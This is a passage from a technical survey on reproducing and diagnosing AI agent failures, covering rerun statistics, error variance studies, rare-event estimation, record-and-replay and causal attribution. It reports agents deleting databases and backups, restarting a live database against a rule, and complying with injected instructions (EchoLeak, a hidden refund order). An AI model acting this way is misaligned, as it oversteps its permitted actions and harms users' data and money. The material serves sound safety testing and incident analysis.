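Suppose an agent misreads a date in a spreadsheet. The wrong date spoils the result and also causes error messages, which the agent tries to resolve with unusual tools. The run would score low and fail, but keeping the agent to the usual tools wouldn't have corrected the date. The late appearance of the gap fits this explanation at least as well as it fits gradual drift. Failure can also lower the score directly, because a run that breaks down may never reach the tools that finish the job. Lee still found a gap of 0.053 after adjusting for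 run length, but two runs of equal length can be at very different stages of the work.

Early mistakes may still matter even though there is no early gap. The score records only the names of tools, so opening the wrong file counts the same as opening the right one.

Lee calls deviation "a causal mechanism" in the paper's subtitle, but acknowledges that some unobserved factor could produce both the higher scores and the successes. To address this, Lee proposes an experiment that copies runs when they are three-quarters finished, steers some of the copies back to the usual tools and compares the results.

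Until someone does that, the practical benefit is also uncertain. Lee calculates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs at the three-quarter point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that restarted runs would match the tool scores of *successful* runs, but a restarted run can go wrong just as the original could. Across the 515 pairs, 49% of all runs succeeded, so an ordinary restart might achieve only about half the predicted gain. A low score may still be a useful warning that a run is likely to fail, whatever the cause.

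### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is the same on every attempt. They used a standard division from statistics:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the average outcome is from the right one, and variance is how widely individual outcomes scatter around that average. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that chooses a different answer each time has a lot of variance. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 when a model makes the same errors every time and 1 when its errors follow no pattern.

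For coding tasks, error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, was calculated from the pass-or-fail results of software tests. Suppose an agent's code passes a test with probability p. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves p. So for a single test, error-incoherence is the chance that a new run would pass after an earlier one had failed. An agent that fails a test one time in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9 on that test.

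The experiments used models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed software issues and responded to questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts each. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function.

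In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, found that scores varied most between runs on complex tasks involving several applications and least on simple tasks in one. Some failures were still consistent. For example, a model called Doubao scored 0.10 on an expense-reimbursement task in all three runs.

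Results for model size were mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased.

Averaging several answers reduced variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. That could help with questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

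#### Objections to the study

The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, criticizes the study partly for using the word "incoherence", which suggests muddled behavior when the measure is only a ratio. A model that hardly ever makes mistakes can have a very high score. On a pass-or-fail test, an agent's score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when its pass rate improves from 50% to 90%. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that an agent has become less reliable.

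RobertM also argued that the paper gave too much weight to cases where larger models were less consistent, because in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size. One of the paper's authors disagreed in the comments on the post, pointing to two of three settings where greater intelligence clearly went with more incoherent errors. But one of the two was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals and organizations by how intelligent and coherent they seemed, which is weak evidence about how often a model's errors repeat.

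The authors did accept that the word had caused confusion and that their blog post had overstated some implications. In their revised summary, they describe the relationship with model size as inconsistent and the result on longer tasks as the most robust.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the result on longer tasks. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one. If so, the greater variation comes from the question and would appear with any model.

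That objection matters much less for debugging than for theories about how models fail, because if failures on long tasks tend not to repeat, engineers will have trouble reproducing them whatever causes the variation. A bigger problem for debugging is that the multiple-choice prompts included different worked examples on different attempts, so some of the variation in those results, though not in the coding results, came from changed inputs.

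Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM argues that their experiments can't support such a prediction.

### Destructive actions

Wrong answers on a benchmark are a poor proxy for destructive actions such as deleting a database. Fewer studies have measured the damage agents do over repeated runs, and they disagree about how much it varies from run to run.

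*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) covers nine models and 2,128 runs. After each run, a program compared the state of the system with a list of permitted changes, so the results didn't depend on another AI's judgment. All six model families caused irreversible damage, but no task led to damage in every run. The paper compares a passed safety test to one coin flip and recommends checking each irreversible action just before it takes effect. Its evidence for randomness covers only the combinations where the planned statistical test could give a clear answer.

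*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports much steadier results. Four models worked on 36 versions of database tasks, three times each, on several database systems. The outcome was the same across repeats in 94% to 96% of cases.

The high agreement between runs wasn't just the result of most runs doing no damage. On one system, Valkey, 57 of 432 runs in one arm of the study lost data, or about 13%. If every run had carried that same risk, two runs would have had the same outcome only about 77% of the time. The actual agreement was higher, so the losses must have been concentrated in particular combinations of model and task, where they happened repeatedly.

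One such task asked the agent to free up disk space, and agents often deleted the backup because it was the easiest space to reclaim. When a harmful shortcut is this attractive, an engineer may reproduce the failure quite easily. But the severity still varied, and in 215 of the 392 runs with permanent losses in that arm, the agent destroyed only backup copies of the records.

In one run, a Valkey database lost all its data, though none of the agent's commands could have deleted it, so the agent's choices probably didn't cause the loss. Most likely, the harness restarted a busy server, which then loaded an empty data set. If so, an investigator who looked only at the model would have missed the cause.

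The two studies used different tasks, so both could be right about their own. But "no task fails every time" isn't a general rule, because GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in every run of the cleanup-script scenario that Wang and colleagues tested. An engineer can't assume that a destructive failure will be erratic or consistent before trying to repeat it.

The number of failures also depends on how failure is defined. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) reports 13 measured harms in tests of leading models on live database clusters under load. PostgresAI sells database tools and used the benchmark to promote its system for supervising agents, so it had an interest in finding that unsupervised agents cause harm.

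In one task, Claude Fable 5.2, which tied for the top score overall, violated an unstated rule against restarting the database in all five repeats. Three runs broke the live database, and the other two stopped during a rehearsal when they exceeded a safety threshold the model had set. The failure rate is 60% counting broken databases and 100% counting decisions to violate the rule. The second count is more useful for finding a fault in the agent, because the agent made the same decision every time and only the safeguard's effect varied.

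## How many reruns it takes to see a rare failure again and to confirm a repair

An engineer may need hundreds of reruns to see a rare agent failure again, and thousands to confirm that a repair has made it rarer. Both numbers depend on the failure rate.

### The chance of seeing a failure again

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its runs, and no run affects another. One run avoids the failure with probability 1 − p, so n runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

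$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, an engineer who reruns the agent ten times has only about an 18% chance of seeing it again (1 − 0.98^10). Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 runs, because 0.98^n must fall to 0.05.

| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 10 reruns | Reruns for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
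| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

"Could not reproduce" is weak evidence that a failure is gone if it rests on only a few tries. Suppose an engineer starts out thinking it equally likely that the failure still happens in 2% of runs and that it can no longer happen. Ten clean reruns should lower the probability that it still happens only from 50% to 45%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 150 clean reruns.

The original incident is a poor basis for estimating how often a failure happens, because people investigate the runs that failed and ignore the rest. Logs of uneventful runs help by showing how many times the agent did the task safely. If customers ran similar tasks 5,000 times before one customer lost a database, a reasonable first guess is a failure rate of 1 in 5,000. An engineer would then need about 15,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

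### What a series of clean runs rules out

After n clean runs, an engineer can work out which failure rates would have made that result unlikely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, an engineer who sees no failures in 300 runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If one of the 300 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

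An agent that gets through 300 runs without a failure could still have a failure rate high enough to matter. If it fails in 0.3% of runs, it has a 41% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. A company that used it 10,000 times a day would see about 30 failures a day.

Common testing advice calls for far fewer runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests running an agent 10 to 50 times on a task and, if the task is safety-critical, requiring success every time. Fifty clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%. An agent that fails 2% of the time would pass the 50-run test 36% of the time and the ten-run test 82% of the time.

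### Confirming a repair

If a repair removes a failure completely, and the engineer already knows how often it used to happen, the table above gives the number of clean runs needed to confirm the repair. For a failure that happened in 2% of runs, that number is 149.

But the old failure rate is usually an estimate. In the wiki scenario that Wang and colleagues repeated, the agent failed in 12 of 30 runs, which is consistent with a true rate between about 23% and 59%. Twelve clean runs would be convincing even at the low end of that range, so a repair to a frequent failure can still be tested with few runs.

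Partial repairs need many more runs, because the engineer has to compare two groups that both contain failures. A standard approximation for the size of each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates before and after the repair. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference between two agents that fail equally often, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance, called the test's power, of detecting a real difference. For a drop from 2% to 1%, the numerator is 7.84 × 0.0295 = 0.231 and the denominator is 0.0001, so each group needs about 2,300 runs.

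| Rate before repair | Rate after repair | Runs in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | about 80 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 |

With 2,300 runs per group, the engineer would expect about 46 failures before the repair and 23 after it. With 300 per group, the expected counts would be 6 and 3, a difference that two identical agents could easily produce by chance.

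The cost depends mainly on how long each run is. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) assumes that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so testing one repair with 4,600 runs would cost $23,000 to $69,000. But Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents a run. At that price, the same test would cost about $140.

An engineer can often save runs by checking results as they come in. But stopping an ordinary fixed-size test as soon as the result looks good produces too many false alarms. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows repeated checking. After each run, the engineer updates the odds between two possible failure rates and stops when the odds favor one strongly enough.

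Suppose an engineer is deciding whether the failure rate after a repair is 2%, meaning the repair did nothing, or 0.2%, meaning it removed nine-tenths of the failures. Starting from even odds, each failure multiplies the odds in favor of the 2% rate by ten, and each clean run multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.2% rate by about 1.018. If the engineer stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way, which keeps each kind of error near 5%, then 162 clean runs in a row would confirm the repair, and two failures in the first 93 runs would reject it. In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing needed 78% fewer runs than testing with a fixed number of runs.

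### When runs are not independent

The calculations so far assume independent runs, but reruns often share conditions that make them succeed or fail together. If an engineer does all the reruns in one afternoon, a slow tool or a partial outage can affect every one. Investigators also save time by restoring a run to a chosen step and letting the model continue from there many times. Every continuation then starts with the same earlier mistakes in its record.

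Suppose an engineer samples m runs from each of k starting points. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the resulting average as

$$\text{Variance} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}$$

The first term comes from differences between starting points and the second from differences between runs that share one. (In their study, the starting points were benchmark questions.) The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between starting points, or $\sigma_b^2 / (\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)$. Dividing the variance above by the variance of km independent runs gives the *design effect*:

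$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If an engineer takes ten samples from each of 30 starting points and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 samples then give about as much information as 300/5.5, or 55, independent runs. If none of the 300 samples failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be roughly 5.5% by the rule of three, compared with 1% for 300 independent runs.

A series with no failures also contains no information about ρ, so the engineer has to assume a value or take one from other data. On the GAIA benchmark, Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.30 to 0.77, mostly with 64 runs per question. Those values describe differences between questions. Moments within one task could differ more or less than questions do, so 0.5 is only a plausible illustration.

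Whether the correction applies depends on what the engineer wants to estimate. Ten continuations from the moment before a deletion can be independent samples of how often that moment leads to a deletion, but they are a poor sample of how often the whole task leads to one.

For the whole task, using many starting points with few runs from each is better. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 400 runs spread over 100 questions give a 68% smaller standard error than 400 runs over ten. Their example assumes a ρ of about 0.83, which is higher than any value they measured, but the reduction would still be 65% at a ρ of 0.5.

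### Failures too rare to sample directly

Direct sampling is impractical for a failure that happens once in a billion runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that estimating such a rate to within about 10% would take 100 billion runs. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate the rates of rare failures from fewer runs.

Some prompts are much more dangerous than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 prompts would be by testing a sample of, say, 1,000. They measure the probability p that each prompt in the sample produces the bad behavior, convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about maximums, suggests that these scores should lie close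 to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fit that line and extend it to a rarity of one in 100,000.

The tests mostly used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, with Claude models from 2024. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

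The forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. They also depended on future prompts resembling the tested ones, which may not hold if attackers adapt or customers start using an agent for new work. The line is fitted to only ten points, so an unrepresentative sample can make its slope badly wrong.

The method also would not reduce the number of reruns an engineer needs after an incident to measure a prompt's failure probability, because it takes that probability as an input. It extrapolates from tested prompts to worse prompts that nobody has tested, which could help a provider predict how often dangerous situations will arise across all its customers.

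**Importance sampling** can estimate the rate of a rare failure from fewer runs. Researchers modify the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from it, and correct for the difference in probability. Suppose the modified model deletes a database in 20 of 100 runs, and each of those 20 runs was 2,000 times as likely under the modified model as under the original. Each deletion then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The 20 deletions add up to 0.01 failures in 100 runs, an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. At that rate, 100 runs of the original model would have a 99% chance of showing no deletions.

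Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this by adjusting a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

They also found that a precise estimate for one prompt can be a poor guide to very similar prompts. They asked another AI to reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the rewording most likely to get one. An engineer who rebuilds an incident from a summary could easily change the failure rate this much without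 noticing.

Yang and colleagues went further and retrained the model to produce the rare event, while penalizing changes that would make the correction unstable. They estimated rates as low as one in a billion. On GPT-2 Small, direct sampling took over 800 times as much computing as their method for events rarer than one in ten million. For more common events, training can take more computing than it saves. In one test with an event rate of about 1 in 10,000, direct sampling needed less than half as much computing as their method. The researchers mostly tested for particular words in outputs of up to 50 tokens, because they could check the true rates of these events.

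**Splitting** uses the original model throughout. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a set of partly written outputs at intervals and sort them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. They copy the likeliest, divide the statistical weight among the copies, and drop some of the rest. The estimate is correct on average however they sort the outputs, but bad sorting makes it noisier. For an event that happens about once in 80,000 times, the best version was a little over twice as efficient as direct sampling. A version that sorted outputs only by how harmful they already looked was less than half as efficient.

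These methods can also fail by returning an estimate of zero, which looks reassuring. Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this can happen for very rare events. It can also happen for less rare ones. When Liu and colleagues tested an older method, Twisted SMC, on requests about illegal goods, it returned zero in a case where direct sampling gave a rate of 0.25%.

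Nearly all of this evidence comes from single responses, and none of these four experiments tested an agent on a long task with real tools. Importance sampling is likely to be harder on such tasks, because the correction multiplies a ratio for every token and small mismatches build up over a long run. The methods of Angell and Yang also require the model's weights, and the best version of splitting requires access to the model's internal activity. Only the provider could use them on a hosted model such as Claude or GPT-6.

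### Practical limits on rerunning

Side effects are often a bigger obstacle to reruns than money. Each time the agent reproduces a database deletion, it destroys the data again, so 149 reruns need 149 fresh copies of the database. Engineers can routinely restore a database, but they can't take back an email or, in many cases, a payment. They have to replace the tools that take these actions with simulations that record what the agent tried to do.

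The simulations make the test less like the original situation. Simulated tools as consistent as Yagubyan's would not trigger a failure that depends on a slow reply or an unexpected error. Huo and colleagues note that a full test of an agent needs something close to the deployed environment, along with checks on every file, database entry and outside service the agent might change. They found little practical support for building such tests. A low failure rate in a simplified environment therefore applies only to that environment, no matter how many runs it is based on.

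Once a provider withdraws a hosted model, customers can no longer measure its failure rate. They can test the replacement, but Wang and colleagues' results for the Replit scenario show that one model can fail often where another never does. If the replacement doesn't fail, the reason could be the repair or the new model. A team that expects to need a before-and-after comparison should rerun the unrepaired agent as soon as possible after an incident.

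### Regression tests when the result is a rate

A regression test repeats an old failing case after each change to check that the fault has not returned. In conventional software, one run is usually enough. For agents, Anthropic's training page *Continuous evals in CI* recommends that the team that owned a production incident write an automated test for it and keep the test permanently. It also recommends that someone review any change to the agent's configuration that lowers the pass rate before the change goes in.

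A rare failure seldom shows up in a single run, so the test has to compare rates over enough runs. Bhardwaj defines a regression as a fall in the success rate by more than a chosen margin, and allows a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. A small test of a rare failure should usually be inconclusive, which is more useful than a pass based on too few runs.

Simple thresholds can miss large declines. For a task that should succeed 90% of the time, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests requiring only 80% of runs to succeed, to allow for chance. With ten runs, an agent whose success rate has fallen to 70% would still have a 38% chance of passing. With 50 runs, that chance drops to 8%.

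Large test suites have the opposite problem of raising too many false alarms. If a team runs 50 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one fails when nothing has changed is 92%. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to block code changes because of single noisy runs, and to track overall pass rates over time. This is sensible for gradual changes in quality, but destructive failures need a separate count. If database deletions rose from 0.1% to 1% of runs, the overall pass rate would fall by less than one percentage point.

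Teams can also test for a more common step that leads to the failure. In the earlier example, 10% of runs searched every file for a credential, and 20% of those went on to delete the volume. An engineer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the search, compared with 149 for the deletion. Confirming that a repair has halved the rate takes about 430 runs per group for the search and 2,300 for the deletion. Testing for the search can be misleading, however, because a repair that stops it may leave the agent with another way to find the same credential.

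## Replaying a run and finding the step that decided it

An engineer who has recorded an agent's run can study a failure without reproducing it. If the recording is complete, they can replay each step exactly. To find what caused the failure, though, they have to restore the run to an earlier step, let the model choose again, and see how often the outcome changes.

### Record and replay

Engineers built recording tools for ordinary programs long before AI agents existed. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a Linux debugging tool that began at Mozilla. Because a processor mostly does the same thing when it gets the same inputs, rr records only what enters the program from outside and anything unpredictable inside it, then recomputes the rest during replay.

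When a program reads a file or checks the time, rr saves the result the operating system returns. During replay, rr gives the program the saved result instead of calling the operating system again. Programs that do several things at once are harder to replay, because what they do can depend on which part runs first. For these, rr runs one part at a time and records when it switches. On the main workloads that O'Callahan and colleagues tested, this made programs take less than twice as long to run.

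Replay is also safe to repeat, because rr doesn't carry out file operations a second time. An engineer could replay a file deletion a hundred times without deleting anything. They can also look at details nobody thought to log. *OmniLink* (2026), a paper about a tool for checking programs that do many things at once, describes using rr to replay randomized runs, pause at a particular action and inspect values missing from the original logs.

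The same approach works for an agent if the engineer treats the harness as the program. The recording must include every model response and tool result, every clock reading and random number the harness used, and the order in which they arrived. During replay, the harness runs as usual but receives the stored responses instead of calling the model or touching the database. If the harness builds a prompt that differs from the original, the recording missed something.

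This is a good way to find faults in the harness. Suppose the harness shortened a long tool result and cut off the line showing that production used the same volume. An engineer stepping through the run would see the exact text the model received, and could fix the harness without rerunning the model.

But a recording can't show what the agent would have done if a step had gone differently. Suppose the engineer edits the recording so that the agent's file search finds no token. The next stored response still uses the token, because the model wrote it after seeing the original search result. The engineer has to call the model again to find out what it would do instead. Its new response may lead to commands that have no stored results, so the engineer also needs a working copy of the database and other tools.

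### What investigators need to keep

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the information that would let an outside investigator test possible causes. They want complete inputs and outputs for the model and for each part of the harness, including the model's written reasoning. They also want the exact versions of the model and system, a history of changes to both, and settings such as the temperature and random seed.

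They ask for each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, and for how the agent got access to it. In the PocketOS case, the record of access would have included the token with excessive permissions that was in an unrelated file.

The inputs are easy to neglect because the visible mistakes are in the outputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the inputs matter by having AI models diagnose 220 failed runs. The best method that only read the records picked the same decisive step as human experts 30% of the time when the records were complete, but 17% of the time when the inputs and the description of the system were removed.

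Public reports rarely contain this much. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. The public notices described the attack but left out the product's filters and the model's reasoning. The notices were enough to list possible causes, but not to establish why the agent had complied.

Records can also be deleted before anyone asks for them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. There are good privacy reasons for these policies, but a company that wants to investigate later may have to keep its own records. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a default period, extending it after an incident,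 and sharing redacted versions in ordinary reports.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, and sooner in the most serious cases. Before telling the authorities, they must not change the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

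The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for most systems, so companies can't rely on the original date. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025.

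These rules would probably not have helped much with PocketOS. A coding agent working on a car rental database is unlikely to count as high-risk, and Article 12 doesn't specifically require seeds or complete prompts. Ezell and colleagues also note that a draft code of practice under the Act asked for a "root cause analysis", but the EU had not explained how to do one.

### Why an exact repeat can mislead

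Engineers who run their own model can recompute its responses instead of storing them. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that a local model with a fixed seed reproduces its responses exactly if it handles one request at a time. Exact replay seems to bring back the old method of repeating a failure, changing one thing and checking whether the failure disappears.

Fixing the random seed doesn't isolate the effect of a change, because the change also affects the random draw. Suppose an agent deletes a volume in 2% of runs however the user words the request, and an engineer has found a seed with which it deletes the volume every time. The engineer then adds "please" to the request, and with the same seed the agent now asks the user for help every time.

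The extra word changed the model's scores slightly, so the same random numbers picked different tokens. If an edit changes the scores enough that the new run is effectively a fresh draw, that run has a 98% chance of ending safely, and almost any edit would look like a repair. The engineer might therefore conclude that the wording caused the deletion even if it didn't.

To avoid this mistake, the engineer has to run both wordings with many seeds. If the agent deletes the volume in about 2% of runs with either wording, the wording doesn't matter. Sometimes it matters a great deal, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests. The engineer can't tell these cases apart from one seeded run of each wording, even if each run gives the same result every time it is repeated.

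A model can respond differently to the same text depending on where the text appears to come from. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that moved identical wrong statements between the model's own reasoning and text labeled as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the label raised by 23 to 93 percentage points the rate at which models openly corrected the error. Someone who rebuilds an incident by pasting the old conversation into one long user message could therefore change the agent's behavior, even if the wording stays the same.

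### Restoring a run partway through

Testing what would have happened otherwise requires a snapshot, a saved copy of the agent's environment at a particular step. A snapshot can look complete but leave out something important.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp demonstrated this with 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script instead of a language model to rule out variation from the model. When they restored each state five times with the same seed, the five copies always agreed with each other. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

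The snapshots had saved the files but not the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools failed. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 states matched the original run. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. Comparing final results would also have missed it, because the script retried failed tools and always ended with the same grade. Nobody has measured how often such a mismatch would change what a language model does.

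How closely a restored run has to match the original depends on the question. Stepping through one particular run requires an exact match. Estimating a failure rate only requires that restored runs fail as often as runs of the original system would. In that case, the random tool failures should differ from run to run, because five copies that share a seed count as only one sample of those failures.

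Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend first continuing the restored run without edits and reporting how well it matches the original. They found several methods that restore or rebuild a run and then change something, but no reports of this measurement for any of them.

Editing the agent's history without changing its environment can also produce a situation that would never occur. If an engineer removes a mistaken delete command from the record but leaves the database empty, the agent sees data missing for no apparent reason. This kind of edit can test how the agent responds to the text in its history, but to find the full effect of the mistake, the engineer has to restore the run, including the database, to a point before it happened.

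### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's paper, published in June 2026, describes a program for finding which step of a run caused a bad outcome. The paper's example is a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moved the money, but the agent had already decided to issue the refund.

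The program treats a run as a structural causal model, a set of variables that each depend on earlier ones and possibly on chance. The variables are the starting state, the agent's action and the tool's result at each step, and the outcome. The outcome is a score between 0 and 1 from a rule the engineer supplies, such as 1 if the agent issued an improper refund and 0 otherwise. At each step, the agent draws its action at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state, which includes the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history.

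An intervention sets one of these variables from outside and leaves the earlier part of the run alone. The program offers five:

| Intervention at step k | What changes | Question it could answer about a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing, but the model chooses again | Would the agent usually have made this choice? |
| Action | The engineer chooses the action | Would asking the user have saved the data? |
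| Observation | The engineer replaces the tool's result | Would the agent have stopped if it hadn't found the token? |
| Context | The engineer edits the earlier history | Did an instruction or error message make deletion more likely? |
| Policy | Another model takes over | Would a different model have deleted the volume? |

After any of these changes, the agent makes all its later decisions again. A single continuation could end well or badly by chance, so the program runs many. It reports the share that ended badly, with a confidence interval, and compares that share with the original outcome.

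#### Why irrelevant steps can look like causes

The program starts by resampling each step in turn. It keeps the actions before step k, samples a new action from the model at step k, and continues the run to the end. This measures how much the outcome depended on chance from that step onward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of step k.

Suppose an agent reads a help file, decides to delete a volume, and writes a summary. The help file doesn't affect the decision, which goes wrong 30% of the time and went wrong in the original run.

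| Resampling starts at | Continuations that end badly | Reduction from the original 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the help file | 30% | 70 points |
| Deciding to delete | 30% | 70 points |
| Writing the summary | 100% | 0 points |

The help file appears to matter as much as the decision because going back to the first step gives the agent another chance at the second. In a run with many steps, dozens of harmless early ones could appear to have the same large effect.

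Shah solves this by choosing the *last* step where resampling still makes a clear difference, which Shah calls the point of commitment. In this example, that step is the decision to delete the data. After it, the agent can still write a different summary but can't save the data.

The apparent point of commitment depends partly on how many continuations the engineer runs. If choosing again at a late step would save the data 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 continuations would save it. With 200 continuations, the engineer would expect about ten rescues. The engineer could therefore place the point of commitment earlier in a small test than in a large one. Reporting the rescue rate at every step would be more informative than naming one step.

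The point of commitment also isn't necessarily where the fault is. Suppose the decision to delete goes wrong in only 2% of resamples. Resampling it would save the data 98% of the time, but that large effect mostly shows that the original run was unlucky. To find out why the chance was 2% instead of zero, the engineer has to change a tool result or part of the history and compare failure rates. When the failure is rare, this comparison needs the large groups described in the previous section.

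### When two steps share the blame

A failure can require more than one mistake. Suppose an agent should back up a database and then delete an old test volume. In the failed run, it skipped the backup and deleted the wrong volume. The data would have survived if the agent had done either step correctly. Suppose also that each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the engineer resamples it, regardless of what happens at the other step.

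| What the engineer keeps from the failed run | Chance of losing the data |
|---|---|
| Both mistakes | 1 |
| Only the skipped backup | 0.3 |
| Only the wrong deletion | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

Resampling both steps lowers the chance of loss from 1 to 0.09, so their total effect is 0.91. Resampling either step alone lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two separate effects add up to 1.4, more than the total, because either correction could have saved the same data.

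If the engineer instead resamples both steps and then puts back just one of the mistakes, the chance of loss rises from 0.09 to 0.3. Each step then has an effect of 0.21, and the two effects add up to 0.42, which is too little.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages over the possible orders. Each mistake is the first to be put back in half of the orders and the second in the other half, so its share is

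$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.3) = 0.455$$

The two shares add up to 0.91, exactly the total effect.

The point-of-commitment rule instead picks the deletion, because it came after the backup step. Resampling from the backup step has an effect of 0.91, since it also redraws the deletion, while resampling only the deletion has an effect of 0.7. An engineer who looked only at the rule's result might fix how the agent selects volumes and never notice that it skips backups.

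Shah tested both methods on small artificial models with known answers. In the test with two interacting steps, the program estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps, and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. This is good evidence that the calculation works, but not that the program finds the right step in a real agent's run, which Shah did not test against known answers. Shah also left out real tools with side effects. The program is designed to report how often replayed actions match the original ones, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah's paper gives no figure for this.

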